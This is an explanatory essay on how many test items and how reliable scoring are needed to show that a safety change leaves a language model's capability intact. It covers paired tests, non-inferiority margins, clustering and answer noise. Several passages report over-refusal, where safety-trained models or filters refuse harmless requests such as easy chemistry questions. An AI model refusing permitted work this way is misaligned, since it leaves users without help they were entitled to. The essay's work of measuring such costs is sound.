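# How Many Test Items and How Reliable a Grading Are Needed to Show That a Safety Change Preserves AI Capability

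## What a claim of preserved capability says

Companies and researchers try to make large language models safer by, for example, training them to refuse requests for help with weapons, removing dangerous texts from their training data, or putting a filter between them and their users. A safety intervention is any such change to a model's training, weights, internal activity or surrounding filters. Because an intervention can also make the model worse at ordinary legitimate work, reports of a new one usually claim that the model has kept its general usefulness, or utility, as well as become safer. *QA-LIGN* (2025), which presents a safety training method, is typical. It claims safety gains at "virtually no cost" to core capabilities, based on scores on three public question sets covering school mathematics, science and common sense.

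To support a claim of preserved capability, evaluators nearly always give the same test questions, or items, to the model before and after the safety change, score each answer as right or wrong, and compare the totals. If the totals are close, they conclude that the change preserved the capability. It is not obvious how close the totals must be or how many items the test needs.

### How a safety intervention can cost utility

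Safety fine-tuning is further training, after the main training run, on examples of safe answers, refusals, or people's preferences between answers. It can make a model refuse too readily and can impair skills unrelated to safety. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, attribute part of the damage to interference, in which the weight changes from safety training overlap with those that support earlier skills. They also list other possible causes, including poor training data, badly calibrated refusals and the sensitivity of the benchmark itself, so some of a measured loss may come from the test.

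Unlearning aims to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow pathogens, from a model that already has it. It may also remove related harmless knowledge, so that the model does worse on a medical exam. Developers can instead filter dangerous texts out of the data before training, but a crude filter will also remove textbooks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that models trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on texts about biological threats. It contrasts this with an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around capabilities that remain in place.

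Steering shifts a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while generating an answer. *BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a common version as a shift along a fixed direction. If the same direction matters for reasoning, the model may reason worse on harmless requests.

An external classifier is a separate model that reads the request or the answer and blocks what it rates as unsafe. It leaves the main model's capability unchanged, but users get no help when it blocks a legitimate request. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, put such a filter in front of a small open model. The number of harmful prompts that got an answer fell from 527 to 17 out of 720, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250. A knowledge quiz run on the model without the filter would have shown no loss.

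Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and most tests score it zero, the same as not knowing the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes knowledge that training has destroyed from knowledge that is still present but harder to bring out, and it also lists stiff, heavily hedged prose as a symptom. A right-or-wrong score doesn't clearly distinguish the two knowledge problems, and it mostly misses the change in prose.

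### The alignment tax

The usual name for the loss is the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = score before the intervention − score after it,

with both scores taken on the same stated set of general tasks. A model that scores 80.0% before and 78.4% after has paid 1.6 percentage points. A negative tax is a gain.

Published comparisons do not always fit this definition. *Beyond Creed* (2026) bases its claim of preserved capability on the small spread between fine-tuned models, at most 0.24 points within a model family on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. But the spread would be the same if fine-tuning had lowered every model's score by three points. The level of safety also matters, because a developer can always lower the tax by making the model less safe, so *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the tax at a fixed safety level.

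Sun and colleagues describe the tax as frequent in safety training, so some safety training may not reduce capability. Whether a particular model has lost capability is unknown until someone measures it, and the measurement has some error.

### A thousand items in four cells

Suppose a developer tests both versions of a model on the same 1,000 items. The counts below are invented.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
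|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 742 | 58 |
| Old version wrong | 42 | 158 |

The old version got 800 items right (742 + 58) and the new one 784 (742 + 42), a net loss of 16 items, or 1.6 percentage points. The two versions differ on 100 items (58 + 42), a discordance rate of 10%. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the same table to detect damage from compressing a model. In its notation, *b* is the number of items that only the old version gets right, *c* is the number that only the new one gets right, and *N* is the total number of items. The loss is (*b* − *c*)/*N* and the discordance rate is (*b* + *c*)/*N*. The 900 items on which the versions agree contribute nothing to *b* − *c*.

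The two figures can change independently. If the split had been 50 to 50, the score would have stayed at 80.0% even though 100 items changed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that when compression changed a model's accuracy by 2% or less, 5% or more of its answers often changed. An unchanged score is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves as it did before, though a user who cares only about the average may not mind.

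### How far chance can move the result

The developer wants to know how the two versions compare on a much larger supply of similar questions, and these 1,000 items are only a sample of them. Another sample of 1,000 would have given slightly different counts, perhaps 51 and 47. The standard error is the typical amount by which the difference in score varies between samples. For a paired comparison, in which both versions answer the same items, it is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*, which is almost exactly 1 point here.

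A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. In the example, it runs from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.6. Loosely, the true changes in this range are reasonably compatible with the data. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% is the share of such intervals that contain the true value over many valid studies, and that any single interval either contains it or does not. An analyst who overlooked the pairing and treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of items would get a standard error of 1.8 points and an interval from a gain of 2.0 to a loss of 5.2.

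A significance test assumes that there is no true change, so each discordant item is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either version. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods that disagree on 9 of 20 instances, with a split of 8 to 1. Nine fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, in 20 of 512 possible outcomes, so the p value is about 0.04, below the conventional threshold of 0.05. In the thousand-item example, a split at least as uneven as 58 to 42 would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the p value is 0.13 and the result is not significant.

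Such a test can produce a false positive, which is a verdict of "changed" when nothing has changed, or a false negative, which is a failure to detect a real change. The threshold of 0.05 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a given size. With 1,000 items and 10% discordance, the developer would detect a true loss of 3 points more than 80% of the time, a loss of 2 points about half the time, and a loss of 1 point less than 20% of the time. These probabilities are calculated before the test. Greenland and colleagues warn that a non-significant result from a test with 90% power does not mean there is a 10% chance that the test missed a real change.

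### No significant difference, and no loss

For the invented model, the best single estimate is that the intervention caused a loss of 1.6 points, and the data are still compatible with a loss of 3.6. If the items resembled real requests, a loss of 1.6 points would mean 16,000 more failures in every million requests. A paper on this model could still truthfully report "no significant difference in general capability (p = 0.13)", which many readers would take to mean that the intervention did not reduce capability.

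Worse, a developer can make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely by testing fewer items. If the example had only 100 items in roughly the same proportions, with six lost and four gained, the p value would rise to 0.75 and the confidence interval would extend to a loss of about 8 points.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes the same problem in a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding veins. The investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled only 100, which left them a 5% chance of finding a significant result even if the difference they were looking for was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

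Around half of scientific papers still misreport a non-significant result as no effect, according to *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025). In work on AI benchmarks, the more common problem may be that papers don't run a statistical test at all. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles, of which 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

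Before testing whether a loss is small, the developer must declare a margin, which is the largest loss it considers acceptable. A non-inferiority test assumes that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the developer needs evidence against that assumption. An equivalence test does the same for gains as well as losses. In practice, the developer can get the result of either test from a confidence interval. Halsey explains that an equivalence test at the 5% level calls for a 90% interval because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests.

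If the margin is 2 points, the developer in the thousand-item example cannot claim that capability is preserved, because the 90% interval reaches a loss of 3.2 points. The test was also too small to show that capability has fallen. Suppose another developer runs a 10,000-item test in which the old version alone is right on 540 items and the new version alone on 460. The loss is 0.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.4. This loss is statistically significant, but the whole interval is below the margin, so this developer has better grounds for claiming preserved capability than the one who reported no significant difference.

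Changing the starting assumption also shifts the burden of a small test from users to the developer. When the developer tests for a significant loss, low power makes a real loss easier to miss, which favours the developer and leaves users with the risk. Under a non-inferiority test, a developer with too few items cannot claim that capability was preserved.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied this reasoning to a model of 4 billion parameters. The training was not a safety intervention, but it used a form of preference training that is also common in safety work. Yuan fixed a margin of 5 points in advance and tested three tasks with 160 items each, so the margin equaled 8 items. The model lost 0.55 points on extracting facts from company filings, and the test established equivalence. It lost 3.52 points on writing structured commands, which was less than the margin, but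 the interval over items was too wide to establish equivalence. It lost 30 points on sorting queries into categories, so an average over the three tasks would not have reflected the result on any of them.

The same study nearly reported a large loss of capability that had not occurred. Partway through training, accuracy on the fact-finding task appeared to fall to 61.6%, because the scorer accepted only exact matches and the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When Yuan counted such variants as correct, accuracy was 98.8%.

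Scoring mistakes can hide a real loss as easily as they can create a false one. In the thousand-item example, the whole loss is 16 items, while a scorer that misjudges 3% of answers gets about 30 wrong for each version. Unless the mistakes fall on the same items both times, most of the misjudged items will be counted in the two cells where the versions disagree. Anyone claiming preserved capability therefore has to establish how many items are needed to bring the interval inside the margin, and how reliable the scoring must be for the counts in those two cells to depend more on the models than on the scorer.

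## Statistical theory: the number of items a claim needs

Before running the test, a developer can calculate how many items it needs from the margin, a guess at the discordance rate, and the error rates the developer is willing to accept. The counts below assume independent items and correct scoring. Related items and scoring mistakes both increase the number needed.

### From disagreements to a number of items

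Give each item a difference *D*: +1 if only the old version gets it right, −1 if only the new version does, and 0 if the two agree. The average of *D* over the test is the measured loss. How precise that average is depends on the variance of *D*, which equals the average of *D*² minus the square of the average of *D*. Since *D*² is 1 on every discordant item and 0 on all the others, its average is the discordance rate, *d*. If the true loss is δ, then

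variance of *D* = *d* − δ².

Kübler and colleagues derive the same expression. The second term hardly matters for small losses. With 10% discordance and a true loss of 2 points, it lowers the variance from 0.1000 to 0.0996. Without it, the standard error of a test with *n* items is √(*d*/*n*). This does not depend on the models' accuracy, so a hard exam and an easy one need the same number of items if the two model versions disagree equally often on both.

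In a non-inferiority test at the 5% level, a model passes if its measured loss plus 1.645 standard errors is below the margin, *m*. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true value 5% of the time, so a model whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing.

Now suppose that the intervention did no harm and the true loss is zero. The measured loss will still vary from sample to sample, but in 80% of tests it will be less than 0.842 standard errors above zero. For 80% power, a loss of that size must still pass, which requires a margin of at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Writing √(*d*/*n*) for the standard error and solving for *n* gives

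*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *d* / *m*² ≈ 6.18 × *d* / *m*².

With 10% discordance and a margin of 2 points, the developer needs 1,546 items. The standard error is then 0.80 points, so the allowance for sampling error, 1.645 standard errors, takes up 1.32 of the 2 points. The remaining 0.68 points equal about 10 items, so the developer passes if the new version's net loss is 10 items or fewer.

| Discordance rate | Margin of 1 point | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 3 points |
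|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,092 | 773 | 344 |
| 10% | 6,183 | 1,546 | 687 |
| 20% | 12,366 | 3,092 | 1,374 |

The number of items needed is proportional to the discordance rate and inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of items. The developer with 1,000 items, 10% discordance and a 2-point margin had only a 64% chance of passing even if the intervention had no effect.

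Many tests have a fixed size, in which case it is more useful to solve for the margin:

*m* = 2.486 × √(*d*/*n*).

For a test with 198 items, the result is about 4.0 points at 5% discordance, 5.6 at 10% and 7.9 at 20%. At 10% discordance, the allowance for chance alone is 3.7 points, so a developer who insisted on a 2-point margin could pass only if the new version beat the old one by at least 4 items.

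### What the discordance rate does to the budget

Pairing keeps these item counts low. Without it, the variance is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy, instead of the discordance *d*. Kübler and colleagues compare the two for accuracies around 50% and discordance around 10%, which they consider typical of models optimised to run more cheaply. The unpaired variance is then five times as large, so an unpaired analysis would need 7,729 items instead of 1,546.

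Nobody knows the discordance rate before running the test, and a pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 20 items out of 200 are discordant, the 95% interval for the rate runs from roughly 7% to 15%, so the number of items required for a 2-point margin ranges from about 1,000 to about 2,300. One solution is to start with a moderate number of items, count the disagreements without looking at which version won them, and then fix the final size. The developer can then use the total, *b* + *c*, to estimate how noisy the comparison is while learning almost nothing about whether the new version is losing.

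Kübler and colleagues also suggest saving money by removing items on which the versions are unlikely to disagree. They could cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by almost half while keeping most of the items that flip. The margin has to change with the item set. If a developer drops half of the items and the versions agreed on all the dropped ones, a loss of 2 points on the full set becomes a loss of 4 points on the remaining items.

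I would expect this trick to be riskier for safety interventions than for compression. 

Compression mostly changes a model's answers on items where it was already unsure, but refusal training can make it fail an easy question about household chemicals because the question mentions a poison. A filter tuned on compressed models could therefore discard the items that the safety change affects.

### When the intervention costs a little

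The counts so far assume a true loss of exactly zero. A safety intervention often has a small cost, and then the test has less room to work with: the distance between the true loss and the margin shrinks from *m* to *m* − δ. The requirement becomes

*n* = 6.18 × (*d* − δ²) / (*m* − δ)².

The next table applies it to a margin of 2 points and 10% discordance. The last column gives the chance of passing for a developer who planned for zero loss and stopped at 1,546 items.

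| True change | Items for 80% power | Power with 1,546 items |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 0.5 points | 989 | 93% |
| None | 1,546 | 80% |
| Loss of 0.5 points | 2,748 | 59% |
| Loss of 1 point | 6,177 | 34% |
| Loss of 1.5 points | 24,675 | 15% |
| Loss of 2 points | no number is enough | 5% |

Under a 2-point margin, a safety change that lowers the score by 1 point is acceptable, but proving this takes four times as many items as it would for a change that causes no loss. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, an audit of claims that compressed models match their originals, points out that the number of items needed grows without limit as the true difference approaches the margin. His own counts assume no difference, so he calls them lower bounds. A developer who expects to lose half a point would need to plan for about 2,750 items.

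Claims about several tasks also require more items. Suppose the developer claims that the loss on each of three tasks is within its margin. The false positive rate needs no correction, because a task with an excessive loss has at most a 5% chance of passing its own test. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all three pass only 51% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all three, the developer needs about 93% power on each, which requires 56% more items per task.

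### Equivalence in both directions

An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain larger than the margin. When the true difference is zero, the developer can now fail on either side, by measuring too large a loss or too large a gain. To keep the total chance of failure at 20%, each side can have only 10%. The bell curve puts that point at 1.282 standard errors, and 1.282 takes the place of 0.842:

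*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × *d* / *m*² ≈ 8.56 × *d* / *m*².

This is about 39% more items than the non-inferiority test needs. With 10% discordance and a margin of 2 points either way, the number rises from 1,546 to 2,141.

Singh uses the smaller constant, 0.842, in a formula for an equivalence test and claims 80% power. His Appendix E.1 justifies 1.645 but not 0.842. With that constant, the test fails to rule out a loss beyond the margin 20% of the time and a gain beyond it another 20%, so the actual power is about 60%. For MMLU, he assumes a discordance rate of 14% and calculates that a 2-point margin requires 2,164 items. An equivalence test with 80% power would need about 3,000.

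His counts are correct for a one-sided non-inferiority test. Most claims of preserved capability call for this test, since few users would object if a safety intervention improved the model's mathematics. An equivalence test is better when a gain would also be a warning sign, for example because the new version has started to write answers in a format that the scorer rates more highly.

The same slip can do little harm when the planned power is high. *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting* (Gondara, Simkin and Devji, 2024) describes an equivalence test for a cancer registry in British Columbia, where language models are used to identify pathology reports of tumours that belong in the registry. Experts classified the same reports without knowing the models' output. The design assumes that experts are right 98% of the time, and it requires 1,506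 reports for a margin of 2 points and a planned power of 97.5%. Its power constant also covers only one side, so the formula gives 95% power when the true difference is zero. In general, the slip doubles the planned failure rate, which adds only 2.5 points here but would add 20 points in a test planned for 80% power.

Their formula also uses the variance for two separate samples, even though the experts and the models read the same reports. If the two usually agree, 1,506 is probably more than the audit needed.

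### Tests that look for a difference

Most published advice on the size of AI evaluations concerns the opposite aim, which is to detect a difference between two models. The standard reference is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. He treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set and gives this formula for a paired comparison of models A and B:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ².

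Here δ is the smallest difference that the test should detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the *z* terms are 1.960 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 7.85. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the models' expected scores varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's score on one question varies across repeated answers, and *K* is the number of answers per question. Together the three terms are the variance of the paired difference. For right-or-wrong scores with one answer per question, this variance is again *d* − δ², so the formula reduces to about 7.85 × *d* / δ².

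In a worked example, Miller calculates how many questions an evaluator needs to detect a difference of 3 points. He sets ω² to 1/9, assumes no randomness in the answers, and gets 969, so he suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions.

The figure of 1/9 comes from an arithmetic slip. Miller assumes that each model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each has a variance of 1/12, and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the difference is then 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12, which lowers the number of questions needed to 727. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. The advice to use 1,000 questions still holds, because the example leaves out random variation in the answers, which increases the number needed. When Miller includes this variation, the smallest difference that a test of 198 questions can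 detect is 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten.

A test of 1,000 items may be too small for a developer who wants to show preserved capability. With a variance of 1/9, equivalent to 11% discordance, 969 items support a non-inferiority margin of about 2.7 points. A margin of 1 point would take nearly 6,900 items.

The table compares the possible aims at 10% discordance, a difference or margin of 2 points, and 80% power. The last two rows assume the true difference is zero.

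| Aim | Multiplier of *d*/*m*² or *d*/δ² | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a loss of 2 points (one-sided) | 6.18 | 1,546 |
| Detect a difference of 2 points in either direction | 7.85 | 1,963 |
| Show that any loss is below 2 points | 6.18 | 1,546 |
| Show that any difference is within 2 points | 8.56 | 2,141 |

At equal size and power, an equivalence test needs slightly more items than a test for a difference, although Gondara and colleagues list smaller samples among the advantages of equivalence trials. A non-inferiority test needs exactly as many items as a one-sided test for a loss equal to the non-inferiority margin.

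### Checking whether a finished test was large enough

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses these formulas to check published rankings. For each pair of models, it computes *N*\*, the number of items needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. It calls the pair resolved if *q* = *N*/*N*\* is at least 1, where *N* is the actual number of items.

On the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved. So were 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, even though that test has 12,032 items. On the leaderboard, every gap of 2 points or less was unresolved and every gap above 5 points was resolved. One gap of 0.46 points, on a test with 10,042 items, had a p value of 0.049 but a *q* of only about one half. To meet the threshold for *q* and count as resolved,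 a gap has to be at least 2.80 standard errors wide, compared with 1.96 for significance.

For a single pair, as Kotawala acknowledges, *q* carries no information beyond the p value. It is also a poor measure of preserved capability, because if the intervention did nothing, the observed gap will be close to zero, making *N*\* very large and *q* very small however many items the developer runs. Using the declared margin in the formula instead of the observed gap fixes this. The developer with 1,000 items, 10% discordance and a 2-point margin then has a ratio of 1,000/1,546, or 0.65, whatever the result was.

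Kotawala also tested the formula on real data. For each of three pairs of models, with gaps between 6.3 and 10.1 points, he drew 1,000 samples of the recommended size from the models' actual answers and ran the significance test on each sample. The test detected the difference in 79.6% to 82.7% of runs, close to the intended 80%. This suggests that the bell-curve approximation is adequate for tests with a few hundred items, though the evidence is weaker for margins of 1 or 2 points because the gaps tested were large.

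Standard power calculators are a more likely source of error. Several return the number of items for one of two separate groups, which users may then multiply by one minus the correlation between the models' scores to adjust for pairing. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.30. Three of the five formulas and tools he examined gave 515 items with this shortcut instead of the correct 1,028. The shortcut omits one model's contribution to the variance, so it halves the required number when the models have similar accuracies. Kotawala mistakenly describes Miller's formula as unpaired, although it subtracts the covariance between the two models. He found that pairing reduces the required number by a median factor of 2.15 relative to an ordinary unpaired formula, not Miller's.

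He also considers evaluators who keep testing until they like the result. A fixed-size test is valid for only one look at the data. If the evaluator may stop at any time, the threshold has to be stricter, which multiplied the required number of items on MMLU-Pro by 2.15. A developer who adds items in batches and stops as soon as the interval fits inside the margin has the same problem and needs a similar increase in items.

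### Choosing the margin

The margin depends on how much usefulness people would give up for the added safety, so no formula can supply it. Clinical researchers face the same decision when they compare a new drug with an established one. Suppose the established drug cures 10 percentage points more patients than a placebo. With a margin of 10 points, a drug that worked no better than the placebo could pass, so the margin must be smaller. Researchers must then reduce it further, to a loss that doctors and patients would accept in return for the new drug's advantages, such as milder side effects.

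This reasoning applies fairly directly to models. If the latest upgrade raised a model's score from 76% to 80%, a margin of 4 points would allow a safety intervention to cancel the whole upgrade, so the margin should be smaller than that. How much smaller depends on how serious the failures are and how much safety the intervention adds, and reasonable people will disagree about both.

A margin is easier to judge when it is expressed as a change in the number of failures. A 2-point loss raises failures from 20 to 22 per hundred requests for a model that is right 80% of the time, but doubles them, from 2 to 4, for a model that is right 98% of the time. For the cancer registry, Gondara and colleagues justify their margin by saying that a difference within 2% "would be acceptable to us". Under their assumption about experts, that margin would let a model make twice as many mistakes as the people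 it replaces. This may be reasonable in exchange for faster processing, but a reader would want to see the argument.

When the margin is defined as a relative increase in failures, an easy test needs many items. If the developer of the 98% model will accept at most a 10% increase in failures, the margin is 0.2 points. Even with a discordance rate of 2%, the test needs about 31,000 items. A benchmark on which the model is nearly perfect is therefore poorly suited to ruling out a small loss.

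A margin for an average also doesn't limit the loss in any one area. If a fifth of the items are about chemistry and the model loses 10 points on only those items, the average falls by 2 points. Refusal training is likely to cause this kind of uneven loss, so a developer who cares about chemistry students needs a separate margin for chemistry and enough chemistry items to test it.

### Why the margin has to come first

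In Singh's audit, none of the 16 eligible claims about compressed models declared a numerical margin in advance. A developer who chooses the margin after seeing the result can make any result pass. In the thousand-item example, the 90% interval reaches a loss of 3.2 points, so the test passes with a margin of 3.5 points. If the interval had reached 6 points, the developer could have chosen a margin of 6.5. Readers therefore learn nothing about the model from a pass when the margin was chosen this way.

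The interval is still valid when the developer sets the margin after seeing the result, and the data are still hard to reconcile with a loss above 3.2 points. But the developer can no longer claim that the loss met an independent standard of what is acceptable, because the margin was set to fit the result. A developer who fixes the margin in advance can also cheat, by trying several benchmarks or scoring rules and reporting only the one that passes. A convincing plan therefore fixes the margin, the items, the scoring rule and the test in a dated document written before anyone scores the new version.

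A margin declared in advance can still be too wide to be of interest. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models solve the same kinds of logic puzzles in English and Korean, using an equivalence margin of 10 points either way. Across the 12 models that scored above 3% overall, the differences ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, and the equivalence tests passed.

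Three kinds of puzzle had the same underlying puzzles in both languages, which allowed a paired comparison. On these puzzles, the significance test on discordant items found significant differences for four models, all of 4.8 points or less, but the equivalence test still passed. As in the invented 10,000-item test, a difference can be significant and still lie inside the margin. Choi and colleagues did not correct the significance tests for the number of models, so one or more of the four differences may be a false positive.

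Their margin has a rationale, because they had tuned the puzzles to difficulty bands that extend 10 points either side of a target accuracy. A language effect inside the margin is smaller than the precision with which the benchmark defines difficulty. That standard is reasonable for comparing languages on this benchmark but would be too loose for most safety interventions.

### Reporting the tightest margin

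When nobody fixed a margin beforehand, the developer can report the smallest margin that the data support. For non-inferiority, this is the upper end of the 90% interval for the loss:

tightest margin = measured loss + 1.645 × standard error.

The tightest margin is 3.2 points for the thousand-item example and 1.3 points for the other invented test, which has 10,000 items and a split of 540 to 460. Neither figure depends on a judgement about what is acceptable, so readers can compare each with their own margin. Someone who runs a homework helper may accept 3.2 points when a hospital would not. For equivalence, the tightest margin is the end of the 90% interval further from zero.

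*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a null result in a similar form. Ferrara altered the internal computation of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers separated real alterations from sham ones no better than guessing. Over 11,216 paired trials, they scored 0.07 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing, and an equivalence test put this advantage below 0.15 points.

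Most reports of safety interventions give only two total scores, so a reader can calculate only a worst case. With 1,000 items and scores of 80.0% and 78.4%, the versions disagree most often if they never fail on the same item, which makes the discordance rate 20.0% + 21.6% = 41.6%. The smallest margin the reader can then establish is about 5 points. The developer could reduce it to 3.2 points by also publishing how many items only the old version got right (58) and how many only the new version got right (42).

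## Statistical theory: related items, random answers, small tests and scoring errors

With 10% discordance and a 2-point margin, the simple formula gives 1,546 items. This formula is for unrelated questions and a scorer that makes no mistakes, but few real tests meet either condition. A model may also answer the same question differently on a second run, and the usual confidence interval is too narrow on a small test.

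### Related items

A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage will probably miss several of them, so the ten questions carry less information than ten questions about separate passages. A group of items that share a source, passage or template is called a cluster.

For such tests, Miller recommends a clustered standard error. In a paired comparison, the analyst takes the difference *D* for each item, subtracts the average difference, and adds up the results within each cluster. If *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the cluster totals and *n* is the number of items, then

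clustered standard error = √(*T*<sub>1</sub>² + *T*<sub>2</sub>² + …) / *n*.

The result is close to the ordinary standard error when the items in a cluster are unrelated, because their positive and negative deviations mostly cancel. If the items all move together, their deviations don't cancel, and a cluster of ten items provides only as much information as one item.

Miller compared the two formulas on the scores of Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the number of items needed grows with the square of the standard error, DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,030 unrelated ones, and MGSM's 2,500 about as much as 710.

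These ratios are for the score of a single model. Pairing removes part of the problem, because a hard passage lowers both versions' scores and its effect cancels in the difference. But a safety intervention can affect a whole cluster at once. If the new version refuses to discuss a passage about poisoning, it fails all ten questions on that passage. A developer should therefore calculate the ratio from the differences *D*, not from a single model's scores.

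For planning, survey statisticians use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of items:

design effect = 1 + (*v* − 1) × ρ.

Here *v* is the number of items per cluster, and the intraclass correlation ρ measures how much more alike items in the same cluster are than items in different clusters. With ten items per cluster and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the number of items required rises from 1,546 to 2,937. With a ρ of 0.5, it rises to about 8,500.

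Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by filling in templates. He repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and recorded how much one model's score varied and how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the model's score on the full set.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Intervals containing the pool score |
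|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

All four tests have 100 problems, and their ordinary intervals are about equally wide. Roughly three quarters of the variation in success from problem to problem came from the template, so a second problem from the same template added little information. At that level of correlation, 1,000 problems from 50 templates provide about as much information as 66 unrelated problems. Qiu calculates that going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%.

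Clustering is much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects. Forty tasks from two projects still provided about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The clustered formula needs a fair number of clusters because it estimates the variation between them. Qiu tried the equivalent method of resampling whole clusters, and its 95% intervals contained the pool score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. He also tried estimating ρ from other data, such as a pilot with at least 15 sources or the published results of earlier systems, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources. However, his ρ is for a single model's score, and it varied about tenfold between submissions to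 SWE-bench. A developer comparing two versions would need a ρ for the differences, perhaps from an earlier safety change tested on the same items.

### Random answers

Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same version may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Some of the discordance between two versions is therefore due to chance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between question noise, which comes from sampling the questions, and answer noise, which comes from sampling the model's answers. Wang calls them data noise and prediction noise. In Miller's formula, question noise is the term ω² and answer noise is the two σ² terms. Collecting *K* answers per question and averaging the scores divides the answer noise by *K* but leaves the question noise unchanged.

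Wang measured both kinds of noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that answer noise is usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half of that from answer noise. The ratio was only about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Closely related models tend to find the same questions hard, so the choice of questions has little effect on the gap between their scores. The versions of a model before and after safety training should often be this closely related. The exception is a question that the new version refuses on every run, because averaging over more runs will not change that result.

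HumanEval is a test of 164 programming problems. With one answer per question and an unpaired analysis, the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Wang estimates that either pairing or averaging several answers per question reduces this to 8 points, and that doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

The same arithmetic explains why ten answers per question improved Miller's 198-question test so much, from a smallest detectable difference of 13.2 points to 7.5. With one answer, three quarters of the variance is answer noise. With ten answers, less than a quarter is, and even unlimited answers would only bring the figure down to 6.6. (Correcting Miller's question variance from 1/9 to 1/12 changes 13.2 and 7.5 to 12.9 and 6.8.)

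Averaging several answers to each item reduces the number of items a test needs, but not the total number of answers. Suppose the 10% discordance in the standard example consists of 2 points of question noise and 8 points of answer noise, and the margin is 2 points.

| Answers per item from each version | Items needed | Total answers from each version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,546 | 1,546 |
| 4 | 619 | 2,476 |
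| 10 | 433 | 4,330 |

A developer who can easily get more questions should use one answer for each. Averaging several answers per question is for tests of a fixed size, or for questions that cost a lot to write.

Miller advises against reducing answer noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, unless the model will also be used at the lower setting. In his example, a model's chance of getting each true-or-false question right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below, so the answer noise disappears but the question noise triples. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where answer noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

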